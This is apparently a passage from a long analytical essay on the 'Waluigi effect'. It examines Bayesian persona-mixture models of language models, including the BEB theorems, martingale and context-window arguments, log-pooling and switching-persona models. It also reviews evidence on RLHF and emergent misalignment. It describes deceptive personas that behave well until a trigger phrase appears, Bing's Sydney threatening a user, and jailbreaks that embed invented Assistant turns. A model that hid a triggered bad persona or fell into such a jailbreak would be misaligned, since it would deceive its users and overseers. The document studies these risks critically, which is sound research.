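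The next reason is that reversing a character takes little extra information. A character can be described as a list of traits with a score for each, such as polite +0.8, racist −0.7 and deceitful −0.2. Nearly all the information goes into specifying which traits matter, and each sign takes only one bit. As an invented example, if picking out the luigi from all possible characters takes 100 bits and reversing the important signs takes 5 more, the waluigi's weight before training is around 2⁻¹⁰⁵. After training has found the luigi, the waluigi is only 2⁵, or 32, times rarer than the luigi. The last reason is that heroes in stories often meet villains who reverse their traits. In *101 Dalmatians*, for example, Cruella De Vil arrives soon after a kind couple who love dogs.

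The possibility that a good character is secretly a rebel matters most for a chatbot. Cruella is a separate villain, and her arrival doesn't make the couple cruel. One commenter on the post argued that giving the chatbot a villain to oppose should make it less likely to become one.

The complexity argument depends on how one measures complexity. Another commenter counted tokens instead of bits and found that making a famous character evil took up a fifth to a third of the whole description, which is not negligible. It also isn't clear what the opposite of a character is. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply from September 2023, gives the example of Gandalf, whose waluigi could be Saruman or Sauron, and of a chatbot that answers every query with "plant :3", which has no obvious opposite. A profile of 20 traits can be changed in 20 ways by reversing one trait, and in more than a million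 ways by reversing any combination of them. Reversing a character therefore adds little to the description only if something has already determined which trait to reverse.

Even an easy reversal wouldn't establish the first claim. It shows that training makes the waluigi more likely along with the luigi, but training also makes every openly bad character less likely, and the pretrained model had plenty of those. One commenter found the post's framing bizarre for this reason, arguing that OpenAI's training made mean behaviour harder to elicit from ChatGPT, so each success attracted more notice. Another proposed comparing a raw model with its RLHF-trained version. Arora and colleagues later came close to that test by comparing two Llama 3.1 models. Their result goes against Nardo's claim, since tuning made unsafe behaviour rarer and no easier to bring back.

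### The argument for a one-way collapse

The second claim is the post's conjecture that waluigis are attractors, states that a system falls into and then stays in. A waluigi may do things that a luigi never would, such as declaring a love of croissants. Since the chatbot is a mixture of both, such a line could appear at any token. If it does, the luigi's weight in the mixture drops to zero for good. No line can rule out the waluigi in the same way, because a waluigi posing as a luigi could have written anything that a luigi writes.

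Nardo connected this to the asymmetry of the KL divergence, which BEB uses to define β. If a waluigi sometimes writes a line that a luigi never writes, the average evidence per line for telling them apart is infinite in text from the waluigi and finite in text from the luigi.

The post's evidence came from Bing chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023 and many users knew by its codename, Sydney. Petillo recalls, in introducing an interview with Robert Kralisch about simulator theory, that most of the chatbot's answers were what one would expect from a helpful assistant. But it threatened one user after learning his name and recognising him as someone who tests such systems for flaws. In another conversation it refused to admit a simple mistake and insisted that it had been a "good Bing". Nardo pointed to a list of such conversations in which the chatbot turned rude or rebellious and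 stayed that way. The post's explanation was that polite people are always polite, whereas rude people are polite some of the time, so a rude reply rules out the luigi but a polite reply doesn't rule out the waluigi.

This is weak evidence. The list collected examples of Bing behaving badly, and people share conversations because they went wrong, so conversations that recovered were less likely to be on it. In the exchange Nardo singled out, which began with a question about cinema times for *Avatar*, the user never tried to steer the chatbot back. A commenter who looked at other Bing examples found some where the chatbot returned to stock apologies and users had to coax it into becoming hostile again. Several people reported that ChatGPT went back to its usual manner after a single bad answer.

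The explanation also fits the observation less well than it first appears. If rude people are polite some of the time, a chatbot that has revealed a waluigi should be too. Its staying rude requires the further assumption that the waluigi drops the pretence for good. Nardo responded to the reports about ChatGPT by asking how anyone could know that a polite refusal came from a luigi and not from a waluigi back in disguise. The commenter put the chance of a disguised waluigi at about 10%, because a sincere assistant is the simpler explanation. But if a disguised waluigi can account for any polite reply, conversations that recover can't be evidence against the theory, and those that don't are at most weak evidence for it.

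Another commenter objected that a bad line doesn't always rule out the luigi, because fiction also has good characters who pretend to be bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*. Nardo agreed that such double agents would keep some weight, but guessed that it was small. Such a character will hand over forbidden information to keep up the act, so the difference between a double agent and a truly bad character may not matter much to a developer.

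### The chance of a collapse equals the prior weight

The main objection in the comments was that some chance of a slip at every token makes a slip certain in the end only if luigis had no prior weight. Otherwise, every token without a slip makes a future slip a little less likely. One commenter gave an example simple enough to calculate. A luigi always writes the letter A, and a waluigi writes A or B with equal probability. Each starts with half the prior weight, and the model draws each letter from its current mixture of the two.

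A single B would show that the text comes from the waluigi, since the luigi never writes B. The luigi is twice as likely as the waluigi to write A, so each A halves the odds that the text comes from the waluigi.

| A's so far, with no B | Weight of the waluigi | Chance that the next letter is B | Chance that a B would have appeared by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
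| 2 | 20% | 10% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 5.6% | 44% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 49.95% |

The chance that the first n letters are all A is

½ + ½ · (½)ⁿ

which falls towards one half and never goes below it. The chance of ever seeing a B is therefore 50%, exactly the waluigi's prior weight. As at the help desk, the texts are the same as if someone had picked the writer first, so half of them come from the waluigi, and those are the ones in which a B turns up.

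The same holds for any fixed mixture that writes its own text. Let W be the current weight of the bad component P₋. If the next sentence is x, Bayes' rule changes the weight to W · P₋(x)/P(x), and the model writes x with probability P(x). The average new weight is therefore

Σₓ P(x) · W · P₋(x)/P(x) = W · Σₓ P₋(x) = W

A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. In the toy case, the first letter is A with probability ¾, which lowers the waluigi's weight from ½ to ⅓, and B with probability ¼, which raises it to 1. The expected weight is therefore ¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½, the same as before. The waluigi does lose weight in small steps and can gain it back in one jump, as Nardo argued, but the jump is rare enough to balance the small steps exactly.

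This limit doesn't apply to BEB because its attacker chooses the text. In the worked example for Theorem 1, a component with one part in 26 billion of the weight reached 50% after three sentences drawn from P₋. A mixture generating text on its own would almost never produce those sentences. By a standard bound on martingales, the chance of ever reaching a level c is at most the starting value divided by c, so in self-generated text the component has at most one chance in 13 billion of ever reaching 50%, however long the text runs. Ordinary users are an intermediate case, since they supply part of the text without trying to move the weights in any particular direction. Their messages leave the weights unchanged only if both components predict those messages equally well.

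The calculation assumes that some of the weight belongs to luigis who stay good forever. One commenter doubted that a language model must work this way. A network computes the next token from the text so far, and that computation need not match a choice among characters fixed for the whole text. The network could assign a small constant chance of turning bad at every step, which would make an eventual turn certain. But a character with that chance can change sides, so the latent is no longer fixed.

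### Waluigis that wait, and models that forget

Nardo accepted the calculation but replied that the toy example used the wrong kind of waluigi. Pretraining and RLHF would already have removed a waluigi that reveals itself half the time. Those left would be deceptive from the start, and each would reveal itself only when triggered by some phrase.

Suppose that 1% of the weight belongs to waluigis who share a trigger phrase and write exactly as the luigi would until it appears. Their polite replies are then no evidence against them, so their weight stays at 1% however many replies there are. If a user mentions the phrase, the next reply has a 1% chance of coming from a waluigi. A collapse in any one conversation is no likelier than the prior weight, so the martingale result still holds, but a long record of good behaviour is no longer reassuring. If the user samples that reply 100 times, the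 chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Commenters offered a better defence of the conjecture, based on the model's limited memory. A language model reads only a limited stretch of text, its context window, and in a long enough conversation the oldest text may drop out. Suppose the toy case has a window of ten letters, and a waluigi writes only B's after its first B. When the window holds ten A's, the odds on the waluigi are 1 to 1,024, so its weight is 1/1,025. The weight can't fall lower, because each new A pushes an old one out. The chance that the next letter is a B therefore stays at 1 in 2,050 for as long as the A's continue, so a B is certain to appear eventually.

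In about half of all texts, a B appears within the first ten letters. In the rest, the first B comes an average of 2,050 letters after the tenth. After the first B, every letter is a B, and the luigi's weight stays at zero.

Once the model forgets evidence, the expected weights no longer stay constant. Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a follow-up written later that month, gives the example of a prompt with a 3 followed by zeros and ones. While the 3 is in the context, the model puts little weight on the text being a binary string, but that weight predictably rises once the 3 drops out. In the toy case, the model forgets only A's, which are evidence for the luigi, while a waluigi that has revealed itself keeps producing new evidence against the luigi.

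The collapse depends on the waluigi's persistence. If the waluigi went on mixing A's and B's evenly after the first B, a run of ten A's would eventually push every B out of the window, after 2,046 letters on average. The model would then switch between the two characters indefinitely and spend about half its time with each, again matching the prior weight.

Longer windows weaken the effect very quickly. Each extra letter of memory doubles the wait, so a window of 100 letters would make it about 10³⁰ letters. Memory limits then matter only for waluigis who slip so seldom that even a full window holds little evidence against them. One version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had a window of about 32,000 tokens. A waluigi with an even prior who slips once in 32,000 tokens would still hold 27% of the weight after a full window of good behaviour, and the slip would take about 120,000 further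 tokens on average. Waluigis who slip much more often have lost nearly all their weight by then, and those who slip much less often take even longer to appear. One commenter remembered waluigis appearing sooner than GPT-3's window could explain. Another had never seen one appear unprompted and suspected that the examples were cherry-picked.

Chatbots may not forget in this way. Neel Nanda, commenting on the follow-up, expected nearly all interesting behaviour to happen within 32,000 tokens. Nardo was tempted to defer, but thought people would find ways to fill any window. The commenter Robert_AIZI pointed out that a program can keep the opening text and delete from the middle, and guessed that ChatGPT did so, because users could otherwise have pushed its hidden instructions out of the window. If the kept text identifies the character as a luigi, endless good behaviour becomes stable. Another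 commenter, LeBleu, reported that OpenAI's API deleted nothing and returned an error when a conversation grew too long, so developers had to decide what to cut. Some replaced old messages with a summary.

### From "inevitable" to one possibility among several

An absorbing state is one that a process never leaves once it has entered. In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, the simplest example is a window that holds 2,048 zeros. The most likely next token is another zero, and when it is added, the oldest zero drops out. This leaves the window unchanged, so the model keeps writing zeros. A text can also get stuck in a loop such as "the dog and the dog and", which cycles through the same few windows.

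These loops make a collapse into the waluigi less likely. Suppose that at each token a good character has a small chance a of giving way to a waluigi and a small chance b of falling into a loop, and that neither ever ends. The share of conversations that eventually end up with the waluigi is then a/(a + b). If loops are nine times as likely, that share is at most 10%, however long the conversations run. One critic of the original post thought that the great majority of attractors in generated text were endless repetition, and that sudden changes of personality were much rarer.

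Nardo later agreed with much of this. In the comments, Nardo called the original argument "sloppy", conceded that waluigi transitions "aren't inevitable", and listed repetition as another state a luigi can end up in. Nardo also withdrew the word "attractor" but kept the idea that the luigi's weight grows slowly and reversibly, while the waluigi's can jump to 100% in a single token and stay there. According to the follow-up, waluigis are not the most likely absorbing states.

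It is also doubtful that the collapse is permanent. Tomek Korbak noted in reply to the follow-up that networks of this kind give every token a probability above zero, so a waluigi can always switch back. Nardo answered that the states would be exactly absorbing at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. But at that setting, a mixture doesn't collapse by chance either. In the toy case, A is always the most likely letter, so B never appears.

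### Does human feedback strengthen waluigis?

The mega-post calls RLHF an "irreparably inadequate" solution to alignment. It argues that a deceptive waluigi behaves well while raters are watching, so it gets the same good ratings as the luigi and training keeps both.

A commenter restated this with three characters of equal weight: a luigi, a waluigi and an openly bad one named after Bowser, another Nintendo villain. RLHF removes Bowser and leaves the other two with half each. The total weight on bad characters falls from two-thirds to a half, and the waluigi's odds against the luigi don't change. The waluigi's own weight does rise, from a third to a half, which can sound like support for Nardo.

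Real waluigis would also sometimes slip during training. Another commenter argued that each slip earns a low rating, so every waluigi loses weight roughly in proportion to how often it slips. Suppose the share of its weight a character keeps equals its chance of giving 1,000 rated replies without a slip. A waluigi that slips once in a hundred replies keeps about 0.004% of its weight, while one that slips once in a million keeps 99.9%. Nardo's argument therefore holds for waluigis that slip extremely rarely, but it shows only that they survive, not that they gain weight relative to the luigi.

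One critic argued that a character that behaves well throughout training and later starts ranting about toaster ovens would also earn good ratings, yet nobody expects RLHF to produce it. On this view, training can strengthen a deceptive character only if the character affects the text that raters see in some way that an ordinary luigi, or well-behaved character, doesn't. Nardo replied by imagining a population of 1,000 characters in which the survivors watch the others being killed off and learn to deceive. Another commenter objected that a network contains a single distribution that training adjusts gradually, not a population of characters.

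A commenter proposed the most concrete mechanism. Suppose some internal signal is always positive during training, and the network learns to behave well in proportion to it. If an unusual prompt later makes the signal negative, the behaviour might reverse, and RLHF would not have corrected this because the signal was never negative during training. The commenter had found that a small agent trained to balance a pole became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its training value, and that the right prompt could push some neurons in GPT-2, a small language model, to the opposite sign. The obvious reply was that an incompetent agent has only lost its good behaviour, whereas a waluigi would have to do the opposite.

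Nardo also cited Perez and colleagues' finding that some undesirable behaviours grow more common with more RLHF. A critic replied that those tests mostly asked for one-word answers to yes-or-no questions, which gives a model no chance to collapse during a conversation. Most of the changes also went the way the training intended, with agreeableness and conscientiousness rising and Machiavellianism and narcissism falling. Nardo's remaining evidence was a report by janus that RLHF makes models fall into repetitive text more readily. Commenters pointed out that the model in that report was not trained with RLHF, and that its RLHF-trained successor gave more varied answers when asked for random numbers.

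If waluigis get their weight from the training corpus, changing the corpus should reduce it. One commenter expected that the effect either wasn't real or could mostly be cured by training on many conversations in which an AI assistant stays helpful and corrects its own small lapses. A model would then learn that assistants are a different kind of character from the heroes of novels, with different habits. The commenter was annoyed that Sydney's transcripts were by then part of the training text.

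## What do these arguments assume beyond the mixture itself?

The BEB theorems and the Waluigi argument both begin by writing a language model as a weighted sum of characters. This is always possible. Given any distribution P over texts and any rule f that gives each text a number between 0 and 1, we can put the fraction f(x) of each text x's probability in one pile and the rest in another. Dividing each pile by its total gives two distributions that mix back to P exactly. There are infinitely many such splits, since every choice of f gives one.

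Wolf and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that such a split always exists. Labeling the two parts also requires almost no further assumptions, because the score of the whole is the weighted average of their scores. One part therefore always behaves at least as badly as the whole, and the other at least as well. Nardo had a similar worry about the lack of a "preferred basis", a term from quantum physics for a privileged way of splitting a state into parts.

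### Two splits that prove nothing

The simplest useless split sets both P₋ and P₊ equal to P, with any α. The two components then assign the same probability to every sentence, so no prompt can change their relative weights.

A less obvious way to write a model as a mixture is to sort its conversations by whether they contain a bad sentence. Suppose a chatbot is rude in one conversation in 1,000 and always apologises at once. Let P₋ be its distribution over the conversations that contain a rude sentence and P₊ its distribution over the rest, so the weight of P₋ is α = 1/1,000. A single rude sentence rules out P₊, and the weight of P₋ jumps to 100%. The chatbot still apologises, because after a rude sentence P₋ gives the same distribution over what comes next as the original chatbot.

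The identical halves fail BEB's condition on β because no text is evidence for one half over the other. The sorted conversations fail the condition on γ because P₋ doesn't stay bad. A mixture threatens alignment only if both conditions hold for the same split.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to derive a split from the network itself. The last layer of a language model gives each possible next token a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one. Wolf and colleagues wrote each score as a good part plus a bad part, expanded the exponential as an infinite series, and assigned the terms that contain only the bad part to P₋. They assigned all the mixed terms to P₊, though some could have gone to P₋ instead. If b is the bad part of a token's score, the token's share of P₋ is proportional to eᵇ − 1, which is negative whenever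 b is, so P₋ need not be a probability distribution. The construction also splits the prediction for a single token, whereas the theorems require a split of the distribution over whole texts.

### A villain who reforms when forgiven

BEB's definition requires P₋ to have an expected score of at most γ after every possible prompt. This excludes a villain who insults everyone until somebody forgives him and is gentle from then on. His character is stable, in that he always responds to mercy in the same way, but his expected score is close to +1 after a prompt that contains forgiveness.

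The proof of Theorem 1 needs much less than the definition requires. It uses γ only once, at the end, to bound the score of P₋ after the misaligning prompt s*, so P₋ only has to be bad after that one prompt. The proof finds s* among texts that P₋ might write, so prompts that P₋ would never produce don't matter.

The averaging step guarantees that some text of k sentences carries more than kβ of evidence for P₋. In principle, though, the texts with that much evidence could be exactly the ones after which P₋ no longer behaves badly, for example because somebody has forgiven the villain. The result about randomly drawn prompts can close this gap, but it needs an extra assumption about variance. It shows that a long enough text drawn from P₋ carries sufficient evidence with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose P₋ also still behaves badly after a fraction p of its own texts of that length. If p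 is larger than δ, then at least a fraction p − δ of the texts both carry enough evidence and leave P₋ bad, and any one of them will misalign the model.

Suppose the villain has a 10% chance of forgiving at each sentence of his own texts. With the earlier values (log 1/α = 24, β = 8, ε = 0.1), σ equal to half of β, and δ = 0.4, seven sentences are enough. The villain is still unreformed at the end of 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of his seven-sentence texts. Subtracting δ leaves at least about 8% of those texts that would work as attacks.

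The attack still works without the condition on every prompt, but it is no longer permanent. One forgiving sentence makes the chatbot gentle, even though the villain's weight in the mixture stays near 100%. The April 2023 draft's result that a short friendly message can't undo a long attack depends on P₋ staying bad after that message. Theorem 2 has a similar weakness because the developer writes the opening of the text. If the developer's instructions happen to forgive the villain in advance, the attacker can't undo the forgiveness.

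### Evidence that runs out

The condition on β requires text from P₋ to keep providing evidence against P₊, however long the text gets. This is harder to satisfy than it looks, because P₊ is also a mixture of characters, and each sentence changes the weights within that mixture.

Suppose 1% of P₊ consists of actors, meaning good characters who talk like villains until something serious is at stake. Each rude sentence is 20 times as likely under P₋ as under the sincere members of P₊, but equally likely under P₋ and under the actors. The prior odds of P₋ to P₊ are 1 to 1,000.

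| Rude sentences | Weight of P₋ without actors | Weight of P₋ with actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 29% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 89% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 9.1% |

With actors present, P₊ always gives the rude text at least 1% of the probability that P₋ gives it, so the total evidence for P₋ can never exceed log 100, or about 4.6, however long the prompt. Almost all the remaining weight goes to the actors, and the resulting chatbot sounds villainous but still behaves well when it matters. BEB allows for evidence that fades slowly, but here each sentence soon supplies about a twentieth as much evidence as the one before.

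Whether the β condition can hold depends on what the scoring function measures. If it measures politeness, the actors belong in P₋, and the condition can hold. If it measures serious harm, they belong in P₊ and limit the evidence. Moving them to P₋ anyway would remove that limit, but P₋ would then contain characters who behave well in the cases that matter, so the γ condition might fail.

Wolf and colleagues give a real example of two distributions that fail the condition: the badly behaved copy of Llama 2 and the chatbot, whose predictions converge as the prompt grows. They rightly present this as misalignment. But if the good component of a model adapted to its context in the same way, a longer prompt would eventually stop adding evidence against it.

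Theorems 2 and 3 also assume that, after any prefix, every badly behaved sentence is more likely under P₋ than under P₊. This can fail when a teacher asks for a sample rude letter, because a helpful assistant may well be more likely than an uncooperative villain to write one.

### Whose words count?

Theorem 3 treats a conversation as a single stream of text. Both components assign probabilities to the user's messages as well as to the replies, and a message drawn from P₋ adds about β per sentence to the log odds. The user's messages therefore count as evidence about which persona the chatbot has.

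This would be odd at the help desk. A customer's rude letter is no evidence of which clerk will answer it, unless rude customers tend to get Max. If Vera's and Max's customers write in the same way, the letter has the same probability under P₋ and P₊, so that probability cancels from their ratio. Only the replies are then evidence of which clerk is answering, and no message, however long, would satisfy Theorem 3.

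As argued earlier, a fixed mixture writing its own text leaves the expected weight of P₋ unchanged. This would now apply to the replies, whatever the user typed between them. In the worked example for Theorem 1, an attacker who made a million attempts would have at most about one chance in 13,000 of ever bringing P₋ to 50%.

Real networks probably lie somewhere between these extremes. On internet forums, hostile questions attract hostile answers, so a user's tone gives a pretrained network evidence about the next speaker. Post-training weakens that evidence by supplying many examples of polite replies to rude users. This would fit Kang and colleagues' claim that post-training makes a model's personality largely independent of context. However, Marks and colleagues found that the Assistant's preferences affected a coin flip written in the user's voice, so at least one heavily trained model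 doesn't keep the two speakers fully separate. In the Llama 2 experiment, the prompts misaligned the chatbot only when they contained turn markers. Like the example of the clerks, this suggests that it matters which speaker the network attributes text to.

An attacker can exploit this last point by writing a whole dialogue inside one message, with lines for the Assistant as well as the user. How much the invented Assistant lines influence the network depends on how well it distinguishes them from its own replies.

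### Reweighting personas or breaking them

For a frozen model, P₋ and P₊ are fixed by definition. Claims about what training does to a mixture also need an assumption about which parts of it change. If training changes only the weights wₖ, it makes sense to ask whether α rose or fell. If it also changes the components Pₖ, then the values of α before and after training are weights on different distributions.

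Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. Emergent misalignment is the broad malice of models trained on insecure code. Under the persona selection model, it results from reweighting, which shifts the Assistant towards darker characters that the network had already learned. Costa and Vicente proposed that the training also damages the network's ability to keep characters apart, which they call persona-model collapse.

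Researchers asked four families of models to play 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora, and to rate 30 statements about moral values from 0 to 5, ten times each. Every family came in an original version, a version trained on insecure code and a control trained on secure code. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, 19% of the original version's answers were 0 or 5, compared with 48% for the control and 73% for the insecure version. The characters also became less consistent. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement, the insecure version's ten answers differed by at least four points, compared with 2 for the control and none for the original.

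A pure shift towards villainy doesn't explain this well. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness low. Most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when answering as themselves, along with nearly everything else. The models hadn't simply become incompetent either, since none of the four families lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a general knowledge test.

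The case for collapse is still incomplete. Much of the lost consistency came from fine-tuning itself. A measure of how repeatable the answers were fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. In one model, Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente counted how many independent directions the internal representations of 1,000 characters effectively used. At the final layer, the insecure version used 10.5% fewer than the original. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, it differed from the control by only half a percentage point, and there was only one training run of each kind. The drop rules out a uniform shift of every character, which would leave the count unchanged, but Costa and Vicente acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a more complicated reweighting. They expect that collapse and reweighting can occur together.

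This evidence concerns training on harmful data. Arora and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 models suggests that ordinary post-training is closer to pure reweighting.

### How much of a person is fixed?

A different doubt concerns the human writers whose text the components are supposed to summarise. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) studied 1,667 Reddit users, using three posts by each user from three different forums. They estimated 26 psychological characteristics from each post, including personality traits, values and attitudes to risk. Their estimates put 72% to 74% of the variance within people, from one post to another, and the rest between people.

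The 74% includes measurement error, because the calculation can't separate a change in the person from a mistake in reading the post. The error may be large. Harry and colleagues used two methods to extract features from each post, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 on individual characteristics, though the overall profiles of a post agreed much better. If half of all the variance were error, 26% would be stable traits and 24% real change. They argue that noise can't be the whole explanation because the shares were so similar across all 26 characteristics, but measurements that were equally noisy for every characteristic would also produce similar shares.

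Even at face value, the finding is compatible with a fixed latent, since each post is a separate document. A mixture can accommodate it if its components are people in particular situations ("Ana, asking for help with debt") instead of people. But the finding makes it less plausible that a component behaves the same way everywhere. If circumstances account for much of how a person writes, a bad person will write decently in many of them, and the condition that P₋ stays bad after every prompt becomes hard to meet if P₋ resembles a human author.

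### Multiplying personas instead of averaging them

So far every model has been an average of its components. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, combine them by multiplication, which is called logarithmic pooling, or log-pooling. Each component Pᵢ gets an exponent bᵢ, the exponents add up to 1, and

P(o) = (1/Z) ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(o)^bᵢ

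where o is a possible outcome, such as the next token, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With Vera and Max at equal weight, the two rules give quite different help desks:

| Next reply | Vera | Max | Average | Log-pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 34% |
| Curt | 9% | 9% | 9% | 32% |
| Contemptuous | 1% | 90% | 45.5% | 34% |

With averaging, sometimes Vera answers and sometimes Max does. Multiplying produces a compromise, so the curt reply that both can tolerate becomes much more common. Multiplying also rules out any outcome that has probability zero under even one component.

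The choice of rule matters for jailbreaks. In a log-pool, the log odds of a bad reply against a good one are the weighted average of the log odds under each component. Suppose that after any prompt Vera favours the good reply by log odds of 10, Max favours the bad one by the same amount, and their exponents are 0.9 and 0.1. The pool then favours the good reply by 9 − 1 = 8, or about 3,000 to 1, however long the prompt is. If the two clerks' probabilities were averaged instead, Max would dominate after about one sentence in his style. The log-pool is only this robust if the exponents stay fixed as text arrives. Lee and colleagues study a single moment and leave the preceding text out of their notation, so their theory doesn't settle whether the exponents would stay fixed.

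There is some reason to think log-pooling describes real networks. Exponentiating a sum of scores gives a product, so any way of writing the last layer's scores as a sum is also a log-pool. But a distribution can be split into a log-pool in many ways, just as it can be split into an average in many ways. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any choice of exponents with at least two above zero, any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split in as many different ways as you like. With two components, for example, one can be tilted towards malice and the other away from it by a compensating amount. The tilts cancel in the product, so in this sense even a harmless model has a malicious component.

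### The "Waluigi emergence" theorem

Lee and colleagues use log-pools to prove a version of Nardo's claim that building a luigi strengthens a waluigi. Give each component a profile

vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − (the average of log Pᵢ under P)

which is positive for outcomes that the component favours. Measure the overlap of two profiles by ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ = Σₒ P(o) vᵢ(o) vⱼ(o), and the size of a profile, ‖vᵢ‖, by the square root of its overlap with itself. A component is aligned with Luigi if its overlap with Luigi's profile v_H is zero or more, and anti-aligned if the overlap is negative.

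Now raise Luigi's exponent by δ and adjust the others so that they still add up to 1. For small adjustments Δbᵢ, the change in log P is approximately Σᵢ Δbᵢ vᵢ. The crucial condition is that the size of this total change must not exceed some small ε. Its overlap with v_H can then be at most ε‖v_H‖, but Luigi's increase alone contributes δ‖v_H‖². The other components have to cancel the difference. They can do so only if anti-aligned components gain weight or aligned ones lose it. Counting each gain or loss in proportion to its overlap, and ignoring a small correction,

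(anti-aligned gains) + (aligned losses) ≥ δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖

Lee and colleagues then take the case where one component, Waluigi, is anti-aligned and no aligned component loses weight, and conclude that Waluigi must gain. This case can't arise as stated, because the exponents add up to 1, so if Luigi gains and only Waluigi can lose weight, Waluigi must lose. The conclusion holds if components with exactly zero overlap can also lose weight. For example, if ‖v_H‖ = 1, the overlap of Waluigi with Luigi is −0.5, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, then Waluigi gains at least 0.08 and the neutral components lose 0.13. Without such neutral components, Luigi's extra weight may come from other friendly characters, with no waluigi involved.

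The limit ε also makes the result less alarming than its name suggests. The waluigi persona gains weight because its gain keeps the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, as the limit requires. Developers who train a model to behave better usually want its behaviour to change, and if they allow a larger change, no waluigi needs to gain weight.

According to a companion theorem, deliberately bringing out the waluigi and then suppressing him is better than strengthening the luigi because it reduces bad outcomes more. The proof shows that an extra direction in which to adjust a model allows a larger improvement for the same total change. It counts only the change made during suppression, not the change needed to bring the waluigi out.

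Lee and colleagues motivate the limit ε by fine-tuning, where each step changes a model only slightly and developers often penalise large departures from the original. Their main text also mentions raising Luigi's weight with a prompt, while the appendix mentions training or steering. The limit fits training better, because a prompt can change behaviour substantially, and jailbreaks are designed to do so. The theorem also does not model new text, so evidence cannot accumulate and a waluigi cannot reveal himself. It therefore bears on Nardo's claim about training, but not on the claim that long conversations end with the waluigi.

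## What changes in the mathematics if the persona can change mid-conversation?

The arguments so far assume that the persona stays the same throughout the conversation. Even Nardo's waluigi is there from the start, although it behaves well at first. The hidden Markov model from the help desk example lets the persona change. In its simplest version, the persona is either good or bad, and before each new sentence it switches from good to bad with probability λ or from bad to good with probability μ.

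The example below applies filtering, the standard method for tracking a hidden state, to these two states. Its numbers are invented rather than fitted to any chatbot. Engineers use the same mathematics to detect when a machine starts to fail, and neuroscientists use it to study how people judge a changing scene.

### One extra step between sentences

Let p be the weight of the bad state given the text so far, that is, the probability that the bad persona wrote the latest sentence. The bad persona can write the next sentence in two ways. Either it was already writing and doesn't give way, which has probability (1 − μ)p, or the good persona was writing and turns, which has probability λ(1 − p). The predicted weight for the next sentence is therefore

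p′ = (1 − μ)p + λ(1 − p) = λ + (1 − λ − μ)p

When the next sentence x arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the same ratio as in a fixed mixture:

new odds = p′/(1 − p′) · P₋(x)/P₊(x)

Here P₋(x) and P₊(x) are the probabilities that the bad and the good persona would write that one sentence. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić, 2015) analyses this recursion for two states with unequal switching rates. Riechers and colleagues treat both fixed and switching personas as hidden Markov models. In a fixed mixture, the states form groups with no transitions between them, and switching rates above zero connect the groups.

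If λ + μ is at most 1, p′ lies between λ and 1 − μ whatever the text, because p lies between 0 and 1. If λ + μ were greater than 1, the personas would tend to alternate from one sentence to the next. *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) describes this alternation for equal rates above one half.

*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) works out how the possibility of a switch affects accumulated evidence when both switching rates equal H. The log odds carried over to the next observation can never exceed log((1 − H)/H) in either direction, which is 2.2 for H = 0.1. When the odds are close to even, allowing for a switch multiplies the log odds by about 1 − 2H. Old evidence therefore counts for less than new evidence. Volunteers judging which of two triangles on a screen was producing a series of stars discounted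 earlier stars in much this way, and adjusted, imperfectly, to how often the source switched.

When the persona can change, the order of sentences matters. In a fixed mixture with the help desk's numbers, three rude and three patient sentences return Max's weight to 1%, whatever their order. If the persona can change, with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, Max's predicted weight for the seventh sentence is 1.1% when the rude sentences come first and 88% when they come last.

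The weight of the bad state approaches its ceiling of 1 − μ only when each sentence carries strong evidence. Weak evidence leaves it lower, because the switching step removes part of the gain after every sentence. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues show that the log odds then settle around a fixed level instead of growing. With both switching rates at 0.05 and only 0.5 units of evidence per sentence, the predicted weight levels off at about 88%, below the ceiling of 95%.

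### The same attack on both models

The worked example for BEB's Theorem 1 had log 1/α = 24 and β = 8. Suppose that ten aligning sentences precede the attack, each worth β′ = 12 units of evidence for the good persona, and that the good persona scores +0.9 on average and the bad one −0.8. In a fixed mixture, the prefix lowers the log odds of the bad persona from −24 to −144, so an attacker who gains 8 per sentence needs 18 sentences to reach even odds. The table compares this with a persona that switches at λ = 0.001 and μ = 0.2, using the weights predicted for the next sentence.

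| Adversarial sentences after the prefix | Fixed mixture: weight of bad | Fixed mixture: expected score | Switching persona: weight of bad | Switching persona: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10⁻⁶³ | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 1 | about 10⁻⁵⁹ | 0.90 | 60% | −0.12 |
| 2 | about 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0.90 | 80% | −0.46 |
| 17 | 0.03% | 0.90 | 80% | −0.46 |
| 18 | 50% | 0.05 | 80% | −0.46 |
| 19 | 99.97% | −0.80 | 80% | −0.46 |

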